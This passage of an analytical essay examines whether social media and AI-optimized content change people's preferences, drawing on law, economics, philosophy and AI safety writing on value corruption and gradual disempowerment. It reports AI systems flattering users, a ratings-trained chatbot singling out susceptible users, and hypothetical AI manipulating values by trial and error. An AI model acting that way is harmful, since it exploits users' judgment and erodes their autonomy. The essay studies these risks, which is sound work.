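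| Claim over children's data | The company collected data from children under 13 without a parent's consent | Whether the children came to any harm |
| Digital Services Act | The company did not properly assess or reduce a serious risk | Whether the risk came about for any identified user |
| Feed statutes | The feed fits the legal definition | Whether the feed is addictive |

Research is least able to answer the question a jury must decide in a personal-injury trial, which is whether social media harmed one particular person, because researchers estimate average effects. In Liu's analysis of trials in which people gave up social media, participants improved by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Suppose social media lowers everybody's well-being by that amount, and that 10% of users fall below the level at which a doctor would diagnose depression. If well-being follows a bell curve,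 about 6.5% would have fallen below that level without social media, so about 35 of every 100 diagnosed users would have avoided the diagnosis. Even on this most favourable reading of the trials, a lawyer with only the average could not show that social media probably caused a given client's depression.

Evidence about the individual plaintiff can raise or lower those odds. They are higher if her symptoms began soon after she joined an app and eased whenever she left it, and lower if she was already ill at 5. The assumption that the apps affect everybody equally may also be wrong. If the same average came from severe harm to a few users, those users would have good cases, and the jury would have to identify them. The law also compensates people whose existing illness was made worse, which is easier to prove than that the illness was caused by an app.

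The cases about misleading the public require much less scientific evidence. If a company's own researchers found links between Instagram and anxiety, as the states alleged, and its executives told parents the opposite, a court can establish the deception by comparing documents. But using internal research as evidence also gives companies a reason not to study harm, since a company that never does has less to disclose in court. The Digital Services Act partly corrects for this by requiring the largest platforms to assess their risks.

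None of these forums has to decide whether a product changed what anyone wants. The closest legal concept is compulsive use, which fits a self-control problem better than a change in preferences. A user can testify that she uses an app more than she means to, but if her tastes have changed, she may be content and have no injury to report. Kirk's trial suggests that a month of exposure to a warm chatbot leaves people more interested in AI companionship. If the exposure does them no measurable harm, a plaintiff would have little to sue over, even if she would not have welcomed the change beforehand.

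For minors, the law mostly leaves the decision to parents and so avoids the question of endorsement. That is a reasonable way to decide who controls a 13-year-old's phone, but it doesn't show what she will want later. Meta's limits could help researchers find out, because they end when a user turns 18. Researchers could compare users who had lived under the limits with 18-year-olds who never had them. If the first group's use rose to the second group's level within weeks of their birthdays, the limits had only held the behaviour down. If it stayed lower, the limits had changed their habits or tastes, and the fixed-choice test, given before and after the birthday, could help to tell which.

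## Whether an engineered preference is still one's own

A user who is content with her changed tastes has no injury to sue over, but that does not settle whether the tastes are still her own. Economists debated a version of this question decades before ranked feeds existed. In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, John Kenneth Galbraith (1998) argued that production in a rich country creates many of the wants it then satisfies. It does this passively, because people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. He called this the dependence effect.

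Galbraith thought that even odd wants could be worth satisfying, but that a producer who creates a want can't claim credit for satisfying it. If demons attacked a man every morning and filled him with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash, it would make sense to help him find some. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up again, he might do better with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith also thought that wants created by producers could not be very urgent. He noted that advertisers spent about $110 billion in 1987, whereas a hungry man doesn't need to be told about food.

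Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that wants are not unimportant just because they are induced. He accepted that people learn most of their wants, and thought that only those for food, shelter and sex were probably innate. If induced wants were unimportant, he argued, literature would be too, since nobody wanted novels before they existed and schools deliberately give pupils a taste for literature that many would not otherwise acquire.

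Galbraith and Hayek may each be right about some wants. Suppose an ordinary evening is worth 10 to a woman. An advertisement makes her feel shabby, so that her evening is worth 7 without a silk shirt and 10 with one. Suppose instead that a friend teaches her to enjoy Jane Austen, so that an ordinary evening is still worth 10 but an evening with a novel is worth 13. She would give up 3 for either the shirt or the novel, so her spending looks the same, but only the novel leaves her better off than she was at the start. A product that dulled ordinary pleasures would create a want like the one for the shirt, though there is little evidence that consumer products do this.

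Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusion would have some validity. He thought no producer could, because sellers compete with one another and because the example of other consumers would soon offset the pressure of any single seller. A ranked feed weakens the second protection, since the company that wants users' attention also selects which other people's examples they see. Even so, the shifts of opinion that researchers measured on X were small and fall far short of determining anyone's wants.

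### Explaining the change without a change of taste

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to explain such changes without supposing that tastes change. They assumed that people have stable and similar tastes for basic things, such as the enjoyment of music, and produce these things for themselves using time, purchased goods and a stock of skill and experience. They called this stock consumption capital.

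In the simplest version, the appreciation M that a listener gets from t hours of music is

M = t·S,

where S is her music capital. At first S is 1, and an hour yields one unit of appreciation. After a year of concerts S is 2, and each unit costs her only half an hour. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, and she spends more hours on music if she now wants more than twice as much of it.

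Stigler and Becker treated heroin as the reverse case, in which use destroys the capital. Suppose a dose yields 2 units of euphoria at first and 1 unit later. A user who once took 5 doses to get 10 units might now take 8 doses to get 8. He takes more of the drug and enjoys it less, but his taste for euphoria has not changed.

Some of the salt evidence fits this account well. If crackers taste saltier to people on a low-sodium diet, those people may want as much saltiness as before but need less salt to get it.

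An article in Mises Daily makes the usual complaint that Stigler and Becker define changes of taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in capital. Stigler and Becker conceded that nobody could prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. The relabelling matters less than it seems to for whether a preference is one's own, because a woman who would not have agreed to a new taste could equally object that she never agreed to acquire the capital behind it.

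Whether a person foresees the consequences matters more. Stigler and Becker reasoned that stopping a heroin user from taking the drug would make him worse off if he had accurately anticipated its consequences. Their reasoning does not apply to a slot player who cannot see the virtual reels and counts some of her losses as wins.

### Four tests and their weak points

Philosophers have mostly asked what makes a want belong to the person who has it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that it depends on whether she wants to have it. Pomona College course notes on his paper define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order volition as a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict wishes that his craving did not move him, so he takes the drug against his own will. The "wanton" has never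 considered which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving.

By this standard the willing addict's want is his own, though Frankfurt added a qualification. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains it, the addict acts freely but lacks free will, because the desire that moves him only happens to be one he wants to act on. He would take the drug even if he changed his mind.

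Marilyn Friedman raised a serious problem for accounts of this kind. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, retells her example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman does not want to wash the dishes, but she has a second-order desire to be free of such disobedient desires. Yet her reluctance seems more truly hers than this second-order desire, because her upbringing drilled obedience into her.

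*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes John Christman's conditions for autonomy, which concern how a desire developed. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Hypnosis that she would have rejected fails this test, and so does an upbringing that left her unable to question it.

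Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, pointed out a difficulty with his own account. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who made her learn. She would have resisted the lessons as a child had she attended closely to them, yet it would be strange to conclude that her love of the piano thirty years later is not her own. He also noted that accidents can affect what a person would have done in imagined circumstances, so whether a desire counts as her own may depend on details unrelated to the desire.

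Jon Elster was concerned with preferences that change because an option is out of reach, without the person noticing why. He called this adaptive preference formation, and his model was the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone knowingly trains herself to want what she can have.

Colburn objects that most preferences form unconsciously. People do not deliberately cultivate hunger or a wish to sleep, and nobody thinks these desires threaten their autonomy. He proposes a narrower standard, under which a want is suspect if its explanation is covert, meaning that it could not explain the want if the person knew about it.

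Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. At the interval, people in the audience want ice cream and believe they want it because it is nice. If they learned about the frames, they might find their own reasons to want it, or come to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames would no longer fully explain a sincere wish for ice cream. An influence passes Colburn's test if it would have worked equally well in the open, even if the person didn't notice it.

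The last approach is to judge a want by what is wanted. Martha Nussbaum argues that deprived people often come to accept their deprivation, so their contentment is poor evidence of how well they are doing. She proposes a list of central human capabilities, including health, practical reason, affiliation with others and play, and judges people's situations by whether they have them. On this kind of account, a want can be faulty even if the person is happy with it and nobody hid anything from her.

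But whether a preference is good for someone is a separate question from whether it is her own. A climber's love of dangerous peaks may be bad for her and entirely her own, while a taste for vegetables implanted by hypnosis would be good for her but not her own. Nussbaum is mainly interested in what governments owe people, and she wants governments to secure the capabilities while leaving people free not to use them. Her account is better at showing when someone's contentment should not settle the matter than at showing whether a preference is that person's own.

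### Manipulation, persuasion and ordinary influence

Hayek's schoolteacher and Crisp's cinema both induce wants, but in different ways. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. By this definition, neither an open appeal to a weakness nor a hidden influence that exploits no weakness is manipulation.

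Suppose a woman comes to want new running shoes. She might end up with the same pair whether she was persuaded, influenced or manipulated. If a friend tells her that they would spare her knees, that is persuasion, because she can weigh the reason and check it. If she wants them after seeing her colleagues' shoes, that is the kind of ordinary influence Hayek described, and nobody was trying to change what she wanted. If an app detects that she buys things when she feels low on Sunday nights, and shows her the shoes then with a fake countdown, that is manipulation.

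Susser and his co-authors hold that manipulation harms people by undermining their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. A runner who had already decided on the shoes after careful thought might see the same fake countdown and buy them only an hour sooner. According to the reply, researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Autonomy can also be reduced without manipulation, as when the fox lost his original want.

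It is less clear whether targeting is manipulation when no person intended it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings learned to single out susceptible users without being instructed to. This was manipulation if targeting only requires a system that finds a person's weakness and acts on it, but not if it requires somebody's intent. The answer makes little difference to the user, except that it affects whom she can blame.

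### When the product has also changed the judge

Frankfurt's test uses a higher-order want to confirm that a lower one is the person's own. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, describes the worry that indoctrination or manipulation may have produced the higher-order want too. Confirming a second-order want would then require a third-order want, which would require a fourth, and so on without end.

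Frankfurt first suggested that a person could end the series of higher-order desires by committing decisively to one of them. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, the philosopher Gary Watson objected that this was arbitrary because it amounted to refusing to go any higher, and Frankfurt later admitted that his account had been "terribly obscure".

Tests that look at a preference's history still have part of this problem. Hyun requires that the values a person judges with have a history free of coercion and manipulation, but someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation. If the person decides for herself, she relies on judgment that the same history shaped. Christman's test has the same weakness, because a user who has come to admire a company may learn exactly how its feed shaped her and see nothing to resist.

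The regress would be fatal only if the person judging had to be free of every influence, and Hayek's argument about literature shows that nobody is. A more modest requirement is that the product should not have shaped the standards by which she judges it. Some products meet this requirement more easily than others. A low-salt diet changes how soup tastes but not a person's views on health, so she can judge her new taste by standards the diet did not change. Nightly conversations with a chatbot about loneliness, friendship and grief may change the standards by which a person would judge those conversations. Kirk's participants who talked to warm chatbots were more likely to see the model as a friend, and that belief would strongly influence how they judged it.

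Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning people to use the product or go without it, then explaining to both groups how it works and asking whether they would accept being changed in that way. If only the users approved, the product probably influenced their approval. But it might have done so by teaching them something, since people who have never talked to a companion chatbot may misjudge what it is like.

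### The same four people

The tests are easiest to compare on particular cases. One woman kept to a low-sodium diet and now likes much less salt in her soup. Another plays slot machines most evenings and wishes she could stop. A third ranks immigration higher among her political priorities after seven weeks of using X with the algorithm switched on. A widower talks to a companion chatbot every night and is content. The table gives the likely result of each test in each case.

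| | Wants to have the want (Frankfurt) | Would accept how it arose (Christman) | Did not form behind the person's back (Elster) | Good for the person (Nussbaum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers less salt | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Usually |
| Slot player who wishes to stop | No | Probably not | No | No |
| X user whose views moved | Yes, if she has thought about it | Unknown | No | No clear answer |
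| Contented chatbot user | Yes | Unknown | Doubtful | Depends on what it replaces |

The woman who eats less salt looks a good deal like the fox, though hers seems the safest case. She gave up salty soup and within months stopped liking it, without noticing how. Elster could answer that she chose the diet knowingly, but she may have chosen it for her blood pressure without expecting her taste to change. Colburn's narrower standard handles her case better, because knowing exactly how taste adapts would not have stopped hers from adapting.

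The customers whose bakers quietly cut the salt in their bread are harder to classify. Their taste would have adapted even if they had known, so the explanation for it is not covert in Colburn's sense. But some of them would have bought their bread elsewhere had they known, which counts as resistance by Christman's test. It is also unclear whether the bakers manipulated anyone. They acted in secret, but they relied on customers being unable to taste a 5% cut, not on a weakness in how customers make decisions.

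The slot player's desire to play fails all four tests. She is Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and she would probably have resisted the habit if she had understood the virtual reels and disguised losses when she started. Her desire would fail even if she were able to stop. Henden reports in *Addictive actions* that many philosophers think addicts can generally refrain, but he argues that a desire can be compulsive without being irresistible. Opportunity matters as well as craving, since some Norwegians with gambling problems quit once the machines were gone.

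The tests would no longer give the same result if she stopped wishing to quit and wanted only to go on playing. By Frankfurt's standard, her desire to play would then be her own, even though the machine, the hidden odds and her losses were the same. Christman's and Nussbaum's tests would probably give the same results as before. A machine that took her savings and also wore down her objections to playing would therefore do better on Frankfurt's test than one that only took her savings.

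The X user's case is hard to judge because information is missing. She may also have changed only her beliefs about the facts, not what she cares about. If she has never asked herself whether she wants her new priorities, she is a wanton about them in Frankfurt's sense, as most people are about most of their political views. Nussbaum's list does not cover how high a priority immigration should be.

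The experiment did not include Christman's question, which is the useful one here. Researchers could have told participants which kinds of posts the algorithm favoured and asked whether they would have gone along with that. Someone who followed an activist and found his arguments convincing can truthfully say that the arguments changed her mind. The algorithm only introduced her to him, as a friend might. Someone whose view changed because she had seen the same claim two hundred times would give reasons that do not explain the change, and her case is closer to the ice cream.

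The accounts disagree most sharply about the chatbot user. He wants the conversations and is glad he wants them. Even if he could not stop, he would be what Frankfurt calls a willing addict, and on Frankfurt's account the want would still be his own. It is harder to say whether he would accept how the want arose. He might be indifferent to learning that companies adjust a model's warmth according to users' ratings, or he might feel about it as the pianist feels about her teacher and keep the companion anyway. He can see the model's warmth, but some warm models also claim to have had experiences. If his attachment depends on believing those claims, its explanation is covert in Colburn's sense.

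Nussbaum's approach gives less weight to his contentment and more to his circumstances. If the companion fills hours he would have spent alone, it takes nothing from his friendships, though Kirk's trial gives little reason to think its warmth will improve them. If he has stopped returning his daughter's calls, he has lost some of the affiliation on Nussbaum's list. He may not mind, but Nussbaum distrusts that kind of contentment.

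Elster's example of the fox and the grapes suggests a way to test the widower's preference. He may say that people are tiring and that the companion is better company, though nobody has invited him anywhere for a year. If his neighbours began asking him to dinner every week and he stopped finding people tiring, his opinion was sour grapes. If he went to these dinners for several months and still preferred the companion, a lack of company would no longer explain his preference. Frankfurt's and Christman's tests would then both favour leaving him alone, and anyone who wanted to interfere would have to argue that it was for his own good.

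## Is AI-optimized content a mild case of value corruption?

The widower's contentment is hard to judge partly because the chatbot may have shaped the standards he judges it by. Some writers on AI fear the same problem on a much larger scale. They call it value corruption, which happens when some influence makes a person's values worse by the standards the person held or would hold on good reflection.

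The fear is that human judgment, which developed under a narrow range of inputs, may be reliable only within that range. An AI system that searches very widely for whatever people approve of will reach inputs far outside it. People may approve of some of these inputs only because they misunderstand them. Other inputs may change what people approve of. Suppose the widower's chatbot companion tells him that it missed him, and he is pleased because he believes it. His judgment has failed, but his values are intact. If after two years he thinks a friend should never need anything from him, his values have changed, and learning how chatbots work might not change them back.

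### From candy bars to culture

*Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, a 2007 blog post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a candy bar as a point in the space of tastes that was missing from the "training dataset" of human evolution. Tasty food used to be healthy, but manufacturers learned to make food that is tasty without being healthy, and customers can't taste whether food is healthy. Yudkowsky expected competition to make this worse. If a game that is 5% more addictive can take half of a rival's customers, companies will keep making their products more addictive well past the point where they harm people. He argued that willpower evolved to resist milder temptations, and he doubted that regulators would help much, since their careers depend on preventing failures that make the newspapers.

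This account doesn't require anyone's values to change, because a man who eats too many candy bars may care about his health as much as ever. Wei Dai extended the idea from appetites to values around 2018 in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the only post filed under the *Superstimuli* reference page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

Programs that learn from data often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and on inputs that someone has searched for in order to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI that was trying to help could corrupt them by accident. It might give people power or put them in new situations faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer options that part of their motivation could not resist, as in a stronger form of social media addiction. It might write, at their request, wrong but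 extremely persuasive moral arguments. By looking for what people like most, it would in effect be searching for inputs that fool their values.

Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. Someone trying to instil a value can easily check whether the target now accepts it, so an AI could learn to do this by trial and error. Defence is harder because nobody has a good way to tell manipulation from useful information. A person could avoid manipulation by cutting off all contact with others, but would also stop learning.

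One objection is that values can't fail the way a program does. A program that labels a cat as a dog is wrong about the cat, but there may be nothing outside a person's values that could make them wrong. Dai answered that values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give nearly random answers elsewhere. His example is someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and who wonders whether she may switch it off if she saves it first, even if she never plans to restart it. Most people have no settled answer, so a clever argument might push them either way without revealing much about what they care about.

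In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to whole cultures. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. Ideas can spread by helping the people who hold them or by exploiting those people's weaknesses. The harm from exploitative ideas has been limited because ideas needed human followers, and communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to fail. People also had time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", as they slowly did with spam and online radicalization.

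AI systems that create, test and spread content could weaken both protections. An idea could persist without human followers, and new ideas could arrive faster than societies learn to resist them. In the worst case, AI content converges on superstimuli that are far more potent than today's social media and reliably override people's judgment and values. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possibility rather than a forecast. They also accept that culture shapes what people want, and note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong to many earlier societies. A large change in values is therefore not necessarily corruption.

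### The argument for continuity

If feeds and chatbots are a mild form of the value corruption people fear from AI, their measured effects are early evidence about it. The argument that they are has several steps.

1. A present-day content system has an optimizer, a proxy for what people value (such as clicks or ratings), and people whose responses supply the proxy.
2. These people are flawed evaluators, who sometimes respond well to things they would reject if they understood them.
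3. Selecting content by the proxy therefore favours some things that people would reject.
4. A far more capable system that searched for human approval would have the same structure.
5. Its search would cover many more possibilities and make better use of feedback.
6. A stronger search against the same flaws finds worse errors, eventually including content that changes the evaluators' values.
7. So today's AI-optimized content is a mild case of value corruption.

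Examples from earlier sections support the first three steps. X ranks posts by predicted reactions, slot players count some losses as wins, and OpenAI released a flattering chatbot partly because users liked it in a trial.

Step 4 fits only some of the systems people fear. A person who used an AI to convert others to a cause would be trying to change their values directly, and wouldn't need their approval as a proxy. The closest present-day comparison is with the experiments on AI persuasion rather than with feeds, because the experiments measured changes of opinion.

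Even if the first six steps are right, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A gentle push on a wardrobe works in the same way as a hard one but may not move it at all. Likewise, today's systems could have the same structure as the feared ones without corrupting anyone's values. Step 7 needs either evidence that some corruption already happens or a reason to think that the amount of corruption is proportional to the strength of the search.

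### Exploited responses, shifted attitudes, corrupted values

The claims that AI content exploits people's responses, shifts their attitudes, and corrupts their values each need separate evidence, but people who discuss AI content often conflate them.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It exploits responses | People use or approve of it more than they would choose in advance, or more than they do once they know how it works | Fairly good for overuse of social media and approval of flattery |
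| It shifts attitudes | People randomly assigned to see it still differ from others after they stop | Small shifts over days or weeks, with little evidence on how long they last |
| It corrupts values | The groups still differ months later on a fixed set of choices, even with the same accurate facts, and the change is for the worse by standards the content did not shape | Almost none; the nearest results are changed policy priorities on X and more interest in AI companionship after a month with a warm chatbot |

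A teenager who watches clips until 3 a.m. and hates herself for it illustrates only the first claim. Her complaint is evidence that her values are intact, since she is using them to judge the app. Yudkowsky's candy bar also illustrates only the first claim, whereas the superstimuli that Kulveit and colleagues describe would fit all three. A reader who misses this difference may mistake the strong evidence about overuse for evidence about values.

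The third claim also requires a standard for what counts as worse. Suppose a man grew up believing that women should not vote, and a talk show gradually changes his mind. His values have become worse by his old standards, but they have probably improved by the standards he would hold on good reflection. When the two conflict, the reflective standard has to take priority, or every moral improvement would count as corruption. Researchers cannot directly observe what a person would conclude on good reflection, but they can approximate it, for example by giving people accurate information, time and opposing arguments.

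### Where present systems differ

Critics of the continuity argument can point out that present systems are optimized to influence behaviour, not values. A feed can usually gain another minute of viewing more easily by showing a better video than by changing what the viewer cares about. But a system can change people without being designed to, as recommenders with long horizons did in simulations. Feeds like X's differ from those recommenders today because they mostly optimize for the response to the next post, but a company could reverse that design choice.

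The measured shifts are also small. Defenders of the argument answer that a weak search should produce small effects, and that an average can hide large changes in a few people, just as it hid the harmful replies of the chatbot trained on ratings. Researchers can check the second answer by looking for a few people who changed a great deal. The first is less useful because if defenders count small effects as confirmation and would have counted large ones as stronger confirmation, they haven't said what would count against the argument. A finding that effects stayed flat as the search grew stronger ought to count against it.

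Some of the effects reverse. People's taste for salt follows their diet, and Norwegians gambled less after slot machines were removed. But reversal requires that people can escape the influence and that someone wants them to. A person can stop using one app, but it would be much harder to leave a culture in which AI systems wrote most of the news, entertainment and conversation. In a small example of this difficulty from the feed experiments, people who switched off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to.

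People, competitors and courts also push back. Readers of *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* objected that customers avoid products they find too tempting. One had never bought the online game World of Warcraft because he strongly suspected he would become addicted, and he thought customers like him would limit how addictive games could profitably become. Another pointed out that in economists' models, giving people ways to control themselves is usually enough, unless they underestimate their own weakness. That exception weakens the objection, because participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

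Competition can make the problem worse, as Yudkowsky expected, or better, if customers reward restraint. OpenAI also began withdrawing its flattering update within days, and Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use. But these corrections all began when someone noticed a problem, and users who are happy with their changed values may never notice one. Pushback therefore protects people well when a product exploits their existing responses, but poorly when it corrupts their values.

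### The history of technology panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, many of them consuming the dramas much as an alcoholic drinks. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses her study to introduce a long series of similar alarms, including Greek philosophers' worries about writing and 18th-century critics' fears of addiction to novels. Orben describes a cycle in which a new technology alarms the public and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing each time because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they have made much progress, attention shifts to a newer technology.

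According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes privacy panics over early portable cameras and, later, drones, which faded as the devices became familiar. It suggests that some concerns about AI may fade too.

The record is a good reason to discount public alarm. If people raise the alarm about nearly every new medium, harmful or not, their alarm is almost no evidence that this one is harmful. This doesn't weaken the other evidence, including the experiments and the argument from optimization.

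Worries about radio may have ended because children were fine, or because people who grew up with radio judged it by standards it had helped to form. Value corruption would make the complaints die out too, so their end doesn't show that nothing happened. The effect of personal experience fits either explanation, but mistaken fear is the simpler one for radio, since people today can easily imagine life without crime dramas.

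A harder problem for the continuity argument is that its first three steps also applied to radio. Producers wanted large audiences, audience size was a proxy for what people valued, and listeners were as flawed as people are now. Anyone who had used those steps in 1941 to predict the corruption of a generation would probably have been wrong. Defenders therefore have to argue that the search for engaging content is different now. Radio serials were the same for every listener, and their makers learned slowly what worked, while a ranking system records each person's reactions and adjusts. But people also claimed that radio was different from what came before. In 1935, one commentator thought it worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out".

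According to the University of Cambridge, a later paper in *Science* by Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argues that research is too slow for products that change daily or weekly and adapt to individuals. A study may be out of date before it is finished, and companies can then cite the lack of evidence as a reason to resist rules. Orben and Matias propose that regulators begin testing safer designs on a lower standard of evidence, and lower it further when a company obstructs outside research. That is sensible for sleep loss or anxiety, where a mistaken intervention does little damage. It is harder to justify for changes in values, because a regulator acting on weak evidence has to decide which values people should have kept.

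### Does the harm grow with the search?

Given the radio case, the argument depends mostly on step 6. Suppose a system generates many replies to a user and shows her the one she will approve of most. For ordinary replies, her approval equals the reply's value to her, which follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. But one reply in 100,000 contains a trick that gets an approval of 10 but has a value of 0.

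| Replies searched | Chance of finding a trick | Average approval of the reply shown | Average worth of the reply shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Searching more replies makes her better off up to 10,000, and a company that had tested only that range would expect the trend to continue. At a million, she almost always gets the trick, and her approval is at its highest. Mild results today are therefore compatible with severe ones later. If no such tricks exist, though, the best reply keeps slowly improving as the search widens. The arithmetic doesn't show which case is real, because that depends on how many tricks human judgment is vulnerable to and how strongly they work.

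Optimization seems to have limits. People liked a moderately warm chatbot more than the warmest one, gull chicks pecked less at the thickest rods, and viewing time can't exceed 24 hours a day. But each of these limits applies to only one dimension. A food developer who has found the best level of salt can then improve the texture, and a system that can vary many dimensions may take much longer to run out of improvements.

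Human reasoning may also be more robust than the comparison with machines suggests. People have reasoned well in cities and laboratories, far from the conditions in which their minds evolved, while the inputs that fool image-recognition programs often differ only slightly from ordinary pictures. People can also check their reasoning against their intuitions. If a theory of society implies killing a class of people, a strong feeling that this is wrong is a reason to doubt the theory. Dai accepted that such checks often work, but thought they would fail when reasoning and intuition erred in the same direction, as in cults and conspiracy theories. Cults and conspiracy theories show that people can find weak points in one another, but not how many more a stronger search would find, or whether any of those would work on most people.

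An experiment could test the early part of the curve. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive the best of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated replies to a question with no agreed answer, such as how much people owe their ageing parents. They would measure approval immediately and again a month later, after explaining how they had chosen the reply. If approval fell more in the groups with wider searches, that would support step 6. Equal falls in every group would suggest that wider searches did not lead to worse errors, at least in that range. The results would be weak evidence about a search a million times larger, and researchers would have to think hard about whether to run one.

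### Shielding beliefs from change

AI could also help groups prevent their members' values from changing at all. If outside media become more manipulative, parents and community leaders will have better reasons to shut them out, and AI will make this easy. Today a family that rejects evolution has to vet books and find like-minded teachers, who are often worse. An AI could write thousands of gripping novels that fit the family's beliefs, teach calculus well without mentioning evolution, and check every message the children receive.

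The family's values have not changed, so by its own standards nothing has gone wrong. But by the standards its members would hold on good reflection, they may end up worse off than if they had been exposed to some bad influences along with good ones. A believer who knew that one assistant would unsettle her faith and another would not might well choose the second, and some company would probably sell it to her, although optimists expect most people to want better-informed beliefs and to meet an honest chatbot eventually. A government could ban such assistants, but it would then be deciding how much outside influence every family must accept, which many countries have declined to do for home schooling.

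Dai noticed that this favours people who are certain. Someone who sees no need for further moral learning can tell an AI to block anything that might change her mind, but someone who thinks she may be wrong can't do that without also blocking the arguments she needs. She could ask the AI to flag one-sided messages and show her the best replies, though she would have to trust that those replies were no more persuasive than they deserved to be.
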